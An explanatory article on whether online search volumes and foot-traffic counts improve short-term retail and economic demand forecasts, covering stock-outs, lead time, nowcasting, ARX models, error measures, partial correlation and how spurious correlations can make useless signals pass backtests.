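# Do search volumes and foot traffic improve short-term demand forecasts?

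## Short-term demand forecasts and the outside signals added to them

A demand forecast estimates how much of a product or service people will want in a coming period. Retailers use forecasts to decide how much stock to order, hospitals to decide how many nurses to put on a shift, and statistical offices to publish estimates before the full returns are in. Short-term forecasts look from a few hours to about three months ahead, and most are based on recent demand, its trend and the time of year. Since about 2009, researchers and firms have also tried adding proxy signals, which are measured quantities other than demand that may move with it. The main ones are how often people search for a product online and how many people walk past or into a shop. These may be useful because people often look up a product, or go to see it, before they buy. It is still an open question whether adding these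 signals makes forecasts more accurate than using past demand alone.

### Demand and sales

Shops can't observe demand directly. Their tills record sales, which fall short of demand when a product runs out. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, describe a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning, having sold 100 units when customers wanted 200. A forecast based on that day's sales starts from half the true demand, and a store that orders by it will probably run out again.

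Products at the Chinese online grocer Dingdong often sell out during the day, so its sales records understate demand. Hourly records from March to June 2024 cover 863 perishable products at 898 stores. The stock-out rate usually fell below 2% after restocking at 6 a.m. and rose to 26% by 8 p.m. Treating sales as demand led to an underestimate of 7.37%. When researchers first estimated the missing demand for the hours when shelves were empty and then forecast from the corrected data, the bias almost disappeared and accuracy improved by 2.73%.

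Stock-outs can also make sales records overstate demand. Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018) point out in *Retail forecasting* that a customer who finds no strawberries may buy raspberries, so that raspberry sales overstate the demand for raspberries. According to an early analysis, *Predicting Demand from Sales Data in the Presence of Stockouts*, the bias depends on how often stock-outs happen, how variable demand is and how strongly demand in one period correlates with demand in the next.

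Most retailers cannot easily correct their sales records for the demand they miss when an item sells out. The published corrections often need stock audits or customer numbers that a retailer does not have to hand, and Fildes and colleagues describe computer stock records as notoriously inaccurate. In most forecasting studies, therefore, "demand" means recorded sales. This can make a proxy signal look less useful than it is. People still search for strawberries after a shop sells out, so a search series could follow demand closely but predict recorded sales poorly.

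### Lead time and the forecast horizon

A forecast is only useful while somebody can still act on it. Lead time is the time between a decision, such as an order or a staff rota, and its taking effect. It sets the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast has to look. For example, if a firm can do nothing about supply or demand for the next two weeks, it needs the forecast for three weeks ahead, according to *rob hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016), a post on the blog of the software company SAS. Short-term forecasts are used to schedule staff, production and transport, according to *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts. In retailing, stores typically replenish their shelves from daily forecasts and distribution centres from weekly ones.

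Suppose a running-shoe shop has a supplier that delivers two weeks after each order. The owner places an order on Monday morning of week 10, and the shoes arrive on Monday of week 12, so the owner needs to forecast demand in week 12. The latest complete week of sales and search data is week 9, which makes the forecast horizon three weeks.

Now suppose the bookkeeper needs until Thursday to reconcile the previous week's takings. On the Monday after week 9, the owner could estimate that week's sales from its searches, three days before the books close. This is called a nowcast, an estimate of demand in the current or just-ended period made before the final figure is available. It may be accurate and useful, but it comes too late to change what was on the shelves in week 9.

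For a statistical office, however, a nowcast can be the whole product, and search data entered forecasting through nowcasting. In April 2009, Google's chief economist Hal Varian and his colleague Hyunyoung Choi noted that official car sales for March would not appear until mid-April, while Google could already report March searches for car shopping. In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Varian and Choi (2009) proposed to "lower the bar and just try to predict the present". Their idea spread quickly, alongside Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from searches. The paper that grew out of it had more than 3,000 citations by the time Varian (2023) reviewed it in *Nowcasting with Google Trends*.

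Many later studies also used nowcasts, but for managers. Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2018), in *Demand forecasting with user-generated online information*, reviewed 61 studies that used searches, social media or online reviews. About 39% relied on nowcasting models, including several on car sales, fashion sales and tourist arrivals, where a manager needs the figure in advance. Only 31% forecast more than one period ahead. Although 95% of the studies concluded in favour of the online data, much of that apparent agreement concerns forecasts that a shop like the one above could not use.

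### The signals

A search index measures how often people search for a term relative to all searches. The best-known, Google Trends, runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the term's peak share of searches in the chosen window. A value of 50 means half that share and doesn't show how many people searched. Naver in South Korea also scales its index to a peak, whereas Baidu in China publishes absolute values. Search data appear in 87% of the studies that Schaer and colleagues reviewed. The forecaster has to choose the search terms, and the right ones can be hard to identify. One team tried "Gifts for colleagues" to predict sales of a wine and cheese product. Another, working on new cars, excluded searches containing "repair" because those come from people who already own a car.

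A pedestrian count is the number of people who pass a point in a street, usually recorded by a sensor or camera. It includes everyone who passes, even commuters and festival crowds with no interest in buying running shoes. It may help a shop that sells them forecast demand because it measures the pool of potential customers.

Store visits, the number of people entering a shop, are closer to the sale. They are either counted at the door or estimated from phone data. The term "foot traffic" covers both store visits and pedestrian counts. A day's takings equal the number of visitors, times the share who buy, times the average amount each buyer spends, and store visits supply only the first of these. Retailers have long been interested in store visits for staffing. In 1998 Lam, Vandenbosch and Pearce modelled daily store sales from store traffic, the type of customer and customers' response to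 the availability of sales staff. Fildes and colleagues reviewed that work twenty years later and found no convincing evidence in it on how accurate the forecasts were compared with other methods.

Other data sources provide similar signals. Data companies collect locations from a sample of mobile phones and scale the sample up to estimate visits to places that have no counter at the door. Others count cars in satellite or aerial photographs of shopping-centre car parks. Payment records can also serve as a signal. In work described in the same review, Ma and Fildes forecast daily sales for 2,000 shops on a Chinese mobile payment platform. Forecasts that used activity across the whole platform were more accurate than those based on each shop's own history.

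A signal's usefulness depends heavily on how long before the purchase it moves. Somebody choosing a car may search for weeks. But Schaer and colleagues note that people often search and buy at almost the same time, which leaves a manager no time to react, and that buyers also search after the purchase for help with using the product. Shoppers who enter a store usually buy or leave within the hour. This week's visits therefore improve a forecast of sales three weeks from now only if they add information about those sales that this week's sales do not provide.

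### Forecasts from past demand alone

Any gain from a signal is measured against a benchmark, a forecast made without the signal. O'Reilly's *Causal Models and Leading Indicators*, a textbook chapter, says the usual benchmark methods are attractive because they require no data except the demand series itself.

The simplest method is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If the shop sold 40 pairs last week, the forecast for every coming week is 40. Where demand has a strong season, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, so the forecast for next January is last January's sales. These simple forecasts can be hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites a finding by the forecaster Steve Morlidge that across several businesses half of the forecasts did no better than the naive one.

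Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of past values, with weights that fall with age. In its basic form the new forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = a\,y_t + (1-a)\,\hat{y}_t$$

where $y_t$ is the demand just observed, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast made earlier for that same period, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.3$, the latest week has a weight of 0.3, the week before it 0.21, and the week before that 0.147. Fuller versions, such as the Holt-Winters method, smooth a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same way. ARIMA, the other standard method, predicts demand, or its change from one period to the next, from its own recent values and from recent forecast errors.

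### The ARX model

The usual way to add a signal is the ARX model, a regression of demand on its own past values and on values of an outside series. Schaer and colleagues write it as

$$y_t = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\,y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j\,x_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is demand in week $t$, and $\alpha_0$ is a constant. The first sum is the autoregressive part (the "AR" in the name). It adds up demand in each of the previous $m$ weeks, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha_i$. The second sum does the same for the external input (the "X"), a signal $x$ such as a search index, over the previous $k$ weeks, with coefficients $\beta_j$. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is the part of demand the model doesn't explain.

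Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fitted model for the shoe shop is $y_t = 10 + 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 0.2\,x_{t-1}$. If the shop sold 40 pairs last week and the search index was 50, the forecast is 10 + 24 + 10 = 44 pairs. If the index had been 70, the forecast would have been 48 pairs.

Lead time limits which values of the signal $x$ a forecast can use. For a forecast three weeks ahead, Schaer and colleagues allow only signal values at least three weeks older than the target week, because later values aren't available when the forecast is made. The model can use its own earlier forecasts in place of missing demand values, but it has no equation for predicting searches. A nowcast doesn't have this restriction and includes $x_t$, the signal from the same period it estimates.

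Having many terms is also a problem, because each extra lag improves the fit to past data whether or not it helps with new data. In Schaer and colleagues' most extreme case, with shares on several social networks as signals, the model had up to 297 coefficients to estimate from 24 observations. They used the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero.

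Removing the second sum leaves a plain autoregressive model. The two models are otherwise identical, so comparing their forecasts shows the effect of adding the proxy signal. Choi and Varian recommended much the same procedure in slides also titled *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*. They suggested fitting the best model available, adding the search data, and seeing how much the forecasts improve on data not used for fitting.

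The word "best" in that recommendation matters because a signal can improve a model that still does worse than exponential smoothing, and nobody should use that model. Schaer and colleagues judged that only 18% of the studies they reviewed had adequate benchmarks. The problem is not limited to research on search data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes papers at leading AI conferences, some of them prize-winning, that tested new methods on seasonal data against benchmarks that did not account for seasonality.

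### Measuring the error

Suppose the shoe shop compares two forecasting methods over four weeks. To keep the arithmetic short, each forecast is made one week ahead. The shop sold 40 pairs in the week before the comparison.

| Week | Demand | Naive forecast | Absolute error | Forecast with searches | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
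| 3 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their direction. It is 15 pairs for the naive forecast and 12 for the forecast with searches. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by that week's demand before averaging, which gives about 49% and 41.5%. The relative MAE is the MAE of the forecast with searches divided by that of the naive forecast. Here it is 12 / 15 = 0.8, so the average error is 20% smaller with searches. A value above 1 would mean the forecast with searches had the larger average error.

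MAPE is popular because it allows comparison between a product that sells in tens and one that sells in thousands. Its serious flaw is that the same miss counts for more when demand is low. In week 3, a miss of 20 pairs against demand of 20 counts as 100%, more than the other three weeks' errors combined. *Error measures*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Low-hanging fruit*, shows the effect with a die. The average roll is 3.5, but a constant forecast of 3.5 has an expected MAPE of 71%, while a forecast of 2 has one of 52%. A forecaster who minimises MAPE will therefore tend to forecast too low. MAPE is also undefined in any week with no sales. MAE can mislead too if a product sells nothing in most weeks, because a permanent forecast of zero can have the lowest MAE but is useless for ordering stock.

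The meaning of a relative MAE depends on the forecast in its denominator. The 0.8 above does not measure how much the searches contributed, because the same model without them might have reached 0.82. When there are many products, Schaer and colleagues average the ratios with a geometric mean, so halving the error on one product and doubling it on another gives an average of 1.

A more accurate forecast may also leave the decision unchanged. If the supplier ships shoes only in cartons of 24, forecasts of 30 and 40 pairs both lead to an order for two cartons. *Error measures* recommends simulating the decisions that follow from a forecast, but says this is usually not easy.

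### Testing on past data

Forecasters check how a method would have performed by running a backtest, which forecasts past periods using only earlier data. The simplest version splits the history once, fits the model on the first part and scores it on the second. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that a poor model can get the best score on such a test only because the second part contains an outlier or a sudden change of level.

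Testing forecasts from a moving starting point reduces the role of luck. With 104 weeks of data, the shop could fit its model on weeks 1 to 52 and forecast week 55, three weeks ahead. It would then refit on weeks 2 to 53, forecast week 56, and continue until the data run out. This gives 50 forecasts to average instead of one. The fitting window can keep a fixed length, as here, or grow as the test proceeds. A fixed window drops old data, which helps if the link between searches and sales is changing but hurts if the link is stable, because the model has less data to learn from.

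For the procedure to work, each forecast must use only information the forecaster would have had at the time. Breaking this rule, usually without noticing, is called look-ahead. In retailing, a familiar example involves weather. Fildes and colleagues note that a test of sales forecasts two days ahead should use the weather forecasts issued two days ahead, which in their experience cost much more to buy than records of the actual weather. Using the actual weather makes the sales forecasts look more certain than they could have been. A backtest has the same fault if it uses searches from week 12 to set an order placed in week 10.

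## When an outside signal can add to past sales

A forecaster can roughly estimate how much a signal could improve a forecast before running a backtest. The improvement depends on how much information the signal adds to past sales. A high correlation between searches and sales is poor evidence that searches add information, because they may move with sales the shop has already recorded.

### Partial correlation

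*Causal models and predictors*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, reports a correlation of 0.62 between the number of storks in a country and its number of births. Someone who knew nothing else about a country could use its storks to estimate its births. But larger countries tend to have more of both, so someone who already knew the country's size would probably learn little from the storks.

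When a shop adds searches to its forecast, past sales play the part of country size. The useful measure is the partial correlation $p$. It is the correlation between two leftovers: the part of next week's sales that this week's sales do not explain, and the part of this week's searches that this week's sales do not explain. As Wuensch (2013) explains in *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*, $p^2$ is the share of the so far unexplained variance that the new predictor explains. It follows from three ordinary correlations:

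$$p = \frac{b - ac}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)}}$$

Here $a$ is the correlation between this week's sales and next week's sales, $b$ is the correlation between this week's searches and next week's sales, and $c$ is the correlation between searches and sales in the same week.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the running-shoe shop finds $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.85$ and $c = 0.9$. A correlation of 0.85 between searches and the following week's sales looks impressive. But

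$$p = \frac{0.85 - 0.81}{0.19} \approx 0.21$$

The 0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9, the correlation that searches would have with next week's sales if searches held no information beyond this week's sales, so only the remaining 0.04 reflects new information. The 0.19 is the share of variance that this week's sales leave unexplained, which in this example is the same for next week's sales and for searches.

Adding the signal to a linear forecast, such as one from an ARX model, leaves a fraction $1-p^2$ of the previously unexplained variance. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{1-p^2}$. For the shoe shop this factor is about 0.978, so using searches cuts the error by about 2.2%. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20 pairs, the typical error falls from 8.7 to 8.5 pairs.

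A signal with a much lower correlation could help more. Suppose the number of people entering local races has a correlation of 0.4 with next week's shoe sales but only 0.2 with this week's. Its partial correlation with next week's sales would be about 0.52, and adding it to the forecast would cut the error by about 14%.

Two real cases had the same raw correlation but different gains in accuracy. *Causal models and predictors* uses monthly sales figures that have a correlation of 0.87 with advertising spending in the same month. Past sales seem to have been a poor guide to future sales, so most of the information in the advertising figures was new. Over twelve monthly forecasts, a regression on advertising had an MAE of 1,954, 59% below the 4,810 of exponential smoothing. If past sales explained nothing, the formula would give a reduction of 51%.

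*Google Searches Predict Unemployment* (Tuhkuri, 2015) also found a correlation of 0.87, this time between the US unemployment rate and an index of searches about unemployment benefits. But the unemployment rates one month and one year earlier already explained 96% of the variance. Adding the searches reduced the average error in estimating the current month's rate by only 4.3%, from 4.58% to 4.38%, and the difference in accuracy between the two models was not statistically significant.

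Similarly, *What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) reports that searches for "flu" and "cold" had a correlation of about 0.95 with the number of flu cases, but simple statistical models did about as well or better. Goel compared this with forecasting clouds in Cold Bay, Alaska, where predicting clouds every day would be about 97% accurate because the town has only ten sunny days a year.

The partial correlation also depends on what else is in the benchmark. Ice cream sales and temperature both peak in summer, so adding past temperatures to a benchmark that already accounts for the season may not improve the forecast. A forecaster who leaves the season out would credit past temperatures with a seasonal pattern that the calendar alone could predict.

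The formula measures only straight-line relationships, so it can miss useful predictors. *Causal models and predictors* gives the example of a mountain resort where demand for sunscreen is high in both the cold skiing season and the warm hiking season. Temperature there has no correlation with demand but is still useful for forecasting it.

### The cost of estimation

The shop would get the full 2.2% gain only if it knew exactly how much weight to give to searches. But it has to estimate that weight from its own records, and the estimate will be somewhat wrong. In a linear regression fitted to $n$ observations, estimating each extra coefficient raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly $1/n$.

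If the owner doesn't know how long customers look around before buying, they might include searches from each of the last four weeks. With 52 weeks of data, estimating the four coefficients raises squared error by about 4/52, or 7.7%. If the three older weeks add nothing to the latest one, the information in the searches lowers squared error by only $p^2$, or 4.4%. The forecast with searches then has about 3% more squared error than the forecast without them, even though the searches contain information about next week's sales.

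With only the latest week's searches, the penalty is 1.9%, and the shop's typical error falls by about 1.3% instead of 2.2%.

More generally, a model can forecast better without a variable that truly affects the outcome. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), a paper on how the two aims in its title differ, gives the condition for linear regression. In terms of the partial correlation, adding $q$ coefficients for a signal pays only if

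$$\frac{n\,p^2}{1-p^2} > q$$

The left side of the condition is about 2.4 for the shoe shop, so its year of data can support one or two search coefficients but not four. The table applies the condition to a signal with four weekly lags.

| Partial correlation of the signal | Cut in typical error if the coefficients were known | Weeks of data needed before four coefficients pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | about 400 |
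| 0.2 | 2.0% | about 100 |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | about 40 |
| 0.4 | 8.3% | about 20 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic for short histories, where the $1/n$ rule understates the added forecast error. They also assume that the link between searches and sales stays the same for the whole period, which is nearly eight years for a weak signal.

Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, used a model of quarterly US inflation to simulate data in which five measures of the business cycle affected inflation. The forecaster knew which five to include but had to estimate their coefficients. With 80 quarters of data, adding the five measures to a model that used only past inflation reduced the squared error of forecasts one quarter ahead by about 5%. With 40 quarters, it increased the error by about 6%. For forecasts four quarters ahead, adding them reduced the error by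 3% with 80 quarters and increased it by 15% with 40.

A partial remedy in the same paper is to average the forecast that uses the signal with the one that does not. Averaging halves the weight on the signal, which cuts the squared error added by estimating the signal's coefficients to a quarter but keeps some of the information. For the shoe shop with four lags, the average would have a squared error about 1.5% below that of the forecast from past sales alone, even though the forecast with searches is 3% worse on its own. Clark and McCracken also derived a formula for the best weights for combining the two forecasts, but a plain average often did as well in their simulations because those weights must also be estimated.

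In the advertising example, adding eleven coefficients for the months of the year raised the MAE from 1,954 to 2,590, and averaging the original regression's forecasts with those from exponential smoothing raised it to 2,861. The test covered only twelve months, so part of these increases may be luck. But the exponential smoothing forecasts were so much worse than the regression's that including them in an average probably could not help much.

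A signal can improve forecasts by less than expected even when estimating its coefficient adds little error. In Tuhkuri's unemployment data, adding searches raised the share of variance explained from 96.2% to 96.9%. That is nearly a fifth of the variance left unexplained, which gives a partial correlation of about 0.43 and a potential cut in error of about 10%. The actual cut was 4.3%. Each model was fitted to 48 months at a time, so estimating one extra coefficient should raise the typical error by only about 1%. The rest of the shortfall more likely arose because the link between searches and unemployment changed during the period.

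### The time between searching and buying

Because of lead time, a forecast can use only older values of the signal. How useful those values are depends on how long people take to decide whether to buy.

The shop owner has data up to week 9 and is ordering shoes for week 12. Suppose a television programme about marathons prompts 100 extra people to search for running shoes in week 9. If they buy that week, their purchases are already in the sales record, and the searches add little. If they buy in week 12, only the search data reflects their interest when the owner places the order. If the programme airs in week 10 and they buy in week 12, neither the search data nor the sales record includes them when the owner places the order.

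Searches should therefore help most when buyers take at least as long to decide as the forecast looks ahead. They should help more with cars and holidays than with chocolate bars and umbrellas, which people buy within minutes of wanting them, usually without searching. *Searching Choices*, a paper on search data and decision-making, draws the same distinction. For many activities, searches show what people are doing now, but when people deliberate for longer, searches can also help predict what they will do later. Schaer and colleagues cite work on car sales by Fantazzini and Toktamysova, who found searches particularly helpful at longer horizons.

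Long deliberation can also make searches harder to use in a forecast. If some car buyers take two weeks to decide and others take four months, a rise in searches is followed by a small rise in sales spread over months. The forecaster needs many lags to capture it, and each one makes the model harder to estimate.

Forecasting the signal to get round the timing constraint helps only if the forecast draws on something besides past searches and past sales, such as the date of a city marathon. For example, the owner could predict week 12's searches and use the prediction to forecast week 12's sales. If the prediction comes only from past searches and past sales, it contains no information that the owner couldn't have put straight into the sales forecast.

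Some published tests used search data that a forecaster would not have had at the time. Schaer and colleagues note that a 36-month test by Barreira and colleagues used future search values. D'Amuri and Marcucci forecast unemployment twelve months ahead with models that lagged search data by at most four months, so the later forecasts needed data on searches that had not yet happened.

A nowcast avoids the constraint and also has a weaker benchmark to beat, because the latest sales figure is missing. Suppose the shoe shop's bookkeeper has not yet closed the books for the week just ended. The latest known sales are a week older, and their correlation with the missing figure is 0.9. Searches for the week just ended also have a correlation of 0.9 with the missing figure. If those searches have a correlation of 0.85 with the previous week's sales, then

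$$p = \frac{0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.85}{\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.2775}} \approx 0.59$$

and searches cut the error by about 19%. When the bookkeeper closes the books, the searches lose most of this value. They still help to forecast the following week, but only by the original 2.2%. A study that reports a large gain from a nowcast therefore gives little idea of what the same searches would do for next week's order.

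Tuhkuri's results also depended on the forecast horizon. Including searches reduced the error by 7.5% one month ahead, increased it by 4% to 17% two to five months ahead, and reduced it by 10% six months ahead. Tuhkuri did not treat the six-month gain as reliable and concluded that searches helped only up to about one month ahead. Yet searches were more strongly correlated with unemployment six months later (0.92) than with unemployment in the same month (0.87). Tuhkuri suggests that much of this came from one large rise and fall around the 2008 crisis, when searches happened to peak six months before the first jump in unemployment.

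### Searches that do not lead to a sale

Many searches have nothing to do with a coming purchase. *Forecasting new product diffusion using both patent citation and web search traffic* divides buying into five stages: noticing a need, looking for information, comparing options, deciding, and what the customer does afterwards. Only searches made before the decision can help predict a sale.

Searches made after a purchase can still correlate strongly with sales, because a month of strong sales leads to many searches for help. But they follow sales the shop has already recorded, so they do little for the partial correlation. They also make the link between searches and sales less stable. Most searches may come from people thinking of buying the product when it is new, but from owners two years later. A coefficient estimated in the first year would then predict too many sales in the third.

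The evidence for such a shift is mixed. Schaer and colleagues cite Smith (2016), who found that the coefficients on some search series changed over time and turned from positive to negative. Schaer and colleagues could not tell whether the relationship had changed or had been a coincidence from the start. In their own test on video games, they found no sign that searches were more useful early in a product's life.

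Forecasters can reduce the problem by choosing search terms that only a future buyer would use. Von Graevenitz and colleagues, also cited in the review, predicted new car purchases from searches for scrappage subsidies, payments for giving up an old car. Similarly, Tuhkuri chose "unemployment benefits" over "jobs" because people with a job often look for another one.

An advertising campaign makes more people search for a product and more people buy it, so searches rise before sales. But the firm knew the campaign's dates before anybody searched. If the benchmark already includes the campaign, searches can add only information about how the response differs from what the firm expected. A competitor or investor without the plan could learn more from the same searches.

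*Causal models and predictors* recommends starting with predictors whose future values the firm already knows, such as holidays and promotions, before trying those it would have to forecast. If a study leaves promotions out of its benchmark, the improvement it attributes to searches may be one the firm could get from its promotion calendar.

News adds noise to search data. Tuhkuri's search index jumped around July 2010, when President Obama signed an extension of unemployment benefits, and again in January 2014, around the time Congress ended it. People probably searched because the rules had changed rather than because they had just lost their jobs.

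Noise lowers the partial correlation proportionally far more than the raw one. Suppose 10% of the variance in the shoe shop's search series is noise. The correlation between searches and next week's sales falls from 0.85 to 0.81, while the partial correlation falls from 0.21 to 0.17 and the cut in error shrinks from 2.2% to 1.4%. This is because most of the variation in searches duplicates past sales, and controlling for past sales leaves only the small useful part and all of the noise.

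### Where the gains should be largest

A signal should add most where past demand is a poor guide or is not yet available.

An outside signal most clearly helps when a product has little or no sales history. A film, for example, has no ticket sales before its opening weekend, so searches cannot duplicate information from them. Goel and colleagues at Yahoo found that searches predicted opening weekends for films, first-month sales of video games and the chart positions of songs days to weeks in advance. But models built from other public data often did better, and adding searches to those models usually improved the forecasts only modestly. Goel's team concluded that searches are most useful where such a model is hard to build.

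A new product also has no past sales from which to estimate the search coefficient. A forecaster has to estimate it from earlier products, which works only if people search for the new one in much the same way. The $n$ in the estimation error is then the number of earlier products, not the number of weeks.

Publishing the figures late has a similar effect, as in the bookkeeper's case. This delay matters most to statistical offices. US unemployment figures, for example, appear almost a month late. A retailer that gets its sales figures every night has little delay to make up for.

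Outside signals can also help during sudden shocks, because a model based on past demand cannot predict a jump unlike any in the recent data. During the recession from December 2007 to June 2009, adding search data reduced the error of Tuhkuri's estimates of current unemployment by 18%, from 7.17% to 5.88%. Over the whole period from 2008 to 2014, it reduced the error by 4.3%.

An average error over many weeks can hide this kind of gain, or improve only because of it. Suppose the shoe shop's forecast misses by 8 pairs in each of 48 ordinary weeks and by 30 pairs in each of four exceptional ones. A signal that halves the error in the exceptional weeks and does nothing in the others reduces the MAE for the year by 12%. Those four weeks may matter most to the owner, but they are so few that a useless signal could do well in them by chance.

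Forecasts based only on past demand react late to turning points, where growth gives way to decline or the reverse. Suppose sales have been steady at 40 pairs a week and drop to 20 for good. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 on the latest week forecasts 34 pairs after the first low week, then 30, then 27. After three weeks, the forecast has fallen only two-thirds of the way to 20. If searches drop a week before sales do, a model that includes search volume can start to adjust before the first low week.

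The model can make that adjustment only if it has learned how strongly sales respond to searches, which is hard to estimate when searches have varied little. *To Explain or to Predict?* lists a small range in the omitted variable among the conditions in which a forecast is better without it. If searches for running shoes have barely changed for two years, the estimated coefficient will be unreliable, and it will probably still be unreliable when searches suddenly double and the owner most needs it.

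## How a useless signal can pass a forecasting test

A signal unrelated to demand can still correlate strongly with it, fit past sales well and even beat the benchmark in a backtest. Sometimes this happens because the signal and demand share a trend or seasonal pattern, as unrelated series often do. Often the forecaster causes it, for example by trying many signals and keeping the best one, using information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast, or choosing a benchmark that is easy to beat.

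### Shared trends

The proportion of marriages held in the Church of England fell between 1866 and 1911, and so did the death rate. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) calculated a correlation of 0.95 between the two. By the usual test, the odds against getting a correlation that high by chance were many millions to one, but Yule thought it was a fluke that would disappear over a much longer period.

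The usual test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before, but a year's death rate is usually close to the previous year's. Forty-six years of fairly steady decline therefore contain much less evidence than 46 independent observations would.

Yule measured the effect by drawing numbered cards and counters at random and correlating unrelated series of ten values. When the values were independent, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as theory predicts. When Yule made each series a running total of the draws, or a random walk, the standard deviation rose to 0.51. In smoother series, whose successive changes were correlated, more than a third of the correlations were above 0.9 or below -0.9.

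A longer history doesn't solve the problem. Chance correlations shrink towards zero as the data grow if the observations are independent, but for long random walks their standard deviation stays at about 0.49. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) describes this exact result by Ernst, Shepp and Wyner. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shows that using distance correlation, a measure that also detects curved relationships, doesn't help either.

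Regression can also make a useless signal look predictive. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated unrelated random walks of 50 observations and regressed one on another. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one in 76 of 100 simulations. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the rate rose to 96%.

Their main remedy was differencing, or modelling the change from one period to the next instead of the level. This reduced the false findings to between 2% and 10%. They also cite a regression of UK consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and one type of spending. The two predictors explained 99% of the variance when the data were in levels, but none when the data were in yearly changes.

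Differencing worked less well when Granger and Newbold added noise to the random walks, which probably made the series more like weekly sales. The test then found false relationships in 7% to 13% of cases. Differencing can also discard useful information if searches and sales really move together in the long run. Granger and Newbold recommended fitting models to both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

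Including past demand gives an ARX model some protection, although Granger and Newbold doubted that this would remove the problem completely. A backtest also helps, since unrelated series tend to drift apart eventually. But if the running-shoe shop has grown throughout its three-year history, adding almost any other series that grew throughout the same period will seem to improve a benchmark that has no trend. The shop could get the same improvement from exponential smoothing with a trend.

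### Shared seasons

Running shoes and sunglasses may both sell best in early summer. If two series follow smooth yearly waves, their correlation over whole years is 0.87 when their peaks are one month apart and 0.5 when they are two months apart. Using week-to-week changes doesn't lower the correlation, because the changes also follow yearly waves one or two months apart. The forecaster has to compare each week with the same week a year earlier, or include the season in both the benchmark and the model with the signal.

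A useless signal is even more likely to look related to demand when there is less than a year of data. Yule considered two waves a quarter of a cycle apart, which have no correlation over a full cycle. Within a tenth of a cycle, or about five weeks of a yearly cycle, each wave is close to a straight line, so their correlation is usually near 1 or −1.

### Choosing from many candidates

Even when the data have no trends or seasons, a forecaster who tries enough signals will find one that fits demand by chance. With 100 independent observations, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1. The chance that it falls about four or more standard errors from zero is roughly one in 10,000. If a forecaster tries 10,000 unrelated series, the strongest correlation with demand will be about 0.4, either positive or negative.

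If the shoe shop found a correlation of 0.4 between the signal and the part of sales that past sales don't explain, it would expect the signal to cut its typical error by about 8%. But if the correlation was entirely due to chance, using the signal would raise the error on new data by about 8%, because the forecast would move up and down for reasons unrelated to sales.

The number of candidates matters less than the amount of data. Google Flu Trends screened 50 million search terms, but with 100 observations, the largest correlation among that many useless series would be only about 0.5. With 400 observations, the largest among 10,000 would be about 0.2. These limits don't hold for series that trend. Of Yule's 600 pairs of random walks, 16 had correlations beyond 0.9, and at that rate more than 250 of 10,000 candidates would have correlations that strong.

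Google once offered a tool that did this screening for anyone. *Google Correlate Whitepaper* (Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues, 2011) presented it as a way to find the searches that best match a given series without knowing beforehand which should matter. Soon afterwards, the R-bloggers post *Google Correlate Certainly Does Not Imply Causation* (2011) reported that the tool tended to find strong matches even for made-up random data. *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* (Richman and Roberts, 2023) measured the risk and found that false matches arose at "exceptionally high frequencies", including for random walks.

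Asking people for search terms may be safer. In work that Schaer and colleagues review, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked more than 500 people for five terms that a given word brought to mind. Their forecasts became steadily more accurate as they added up to 20 terms from these answers. Adding more terms from Google Correlate instead made the forecasts worse, as one would expect if many of the tool's matches were coincidences.

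A short list can also mislead. If 20 useless terms each have a 5% chance of passing a test, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If a study reports only the term that passed, readers can't correct for the other 19.

An analyst can select a signal with hindsight even without formally screening candidates. For example, an analyst who tests forecasts for 2021 to 2023 might include searches for a shoe model because it became famous in 2022. Even if the backtest used only earlier data at every step, it would be unfair, because nobody in 2021 would have known to pick that model. Schaer and colleagues note that most studies, including their own, collected search data after the event, which makes matching keywords fairly easy to find. For a new product, searches have to build up before a forecaster can tell which terms are useful.

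Even with one keyword, a forecaster can get a favourable result by luck, because Google Trends draws on samples of searches and the same request can return different values. Medeiros and Pires (2021) warn in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* that this variation can lead researchers to arbitrary conclusions.

### Information from the future

Preparing the data can bring later information into a backtest. Google Trends sets the peak of the chosen period to 100, so a later peak lowers every earlier value. For a single product, this rescaling usually does little harm because the regression coefficient adjusts to the scale. It matters more when one model covers many products, each scaled to its own peak. A value of 10 in a product's first week then means searches will later rise tenfold, which nobody could have known at the time.

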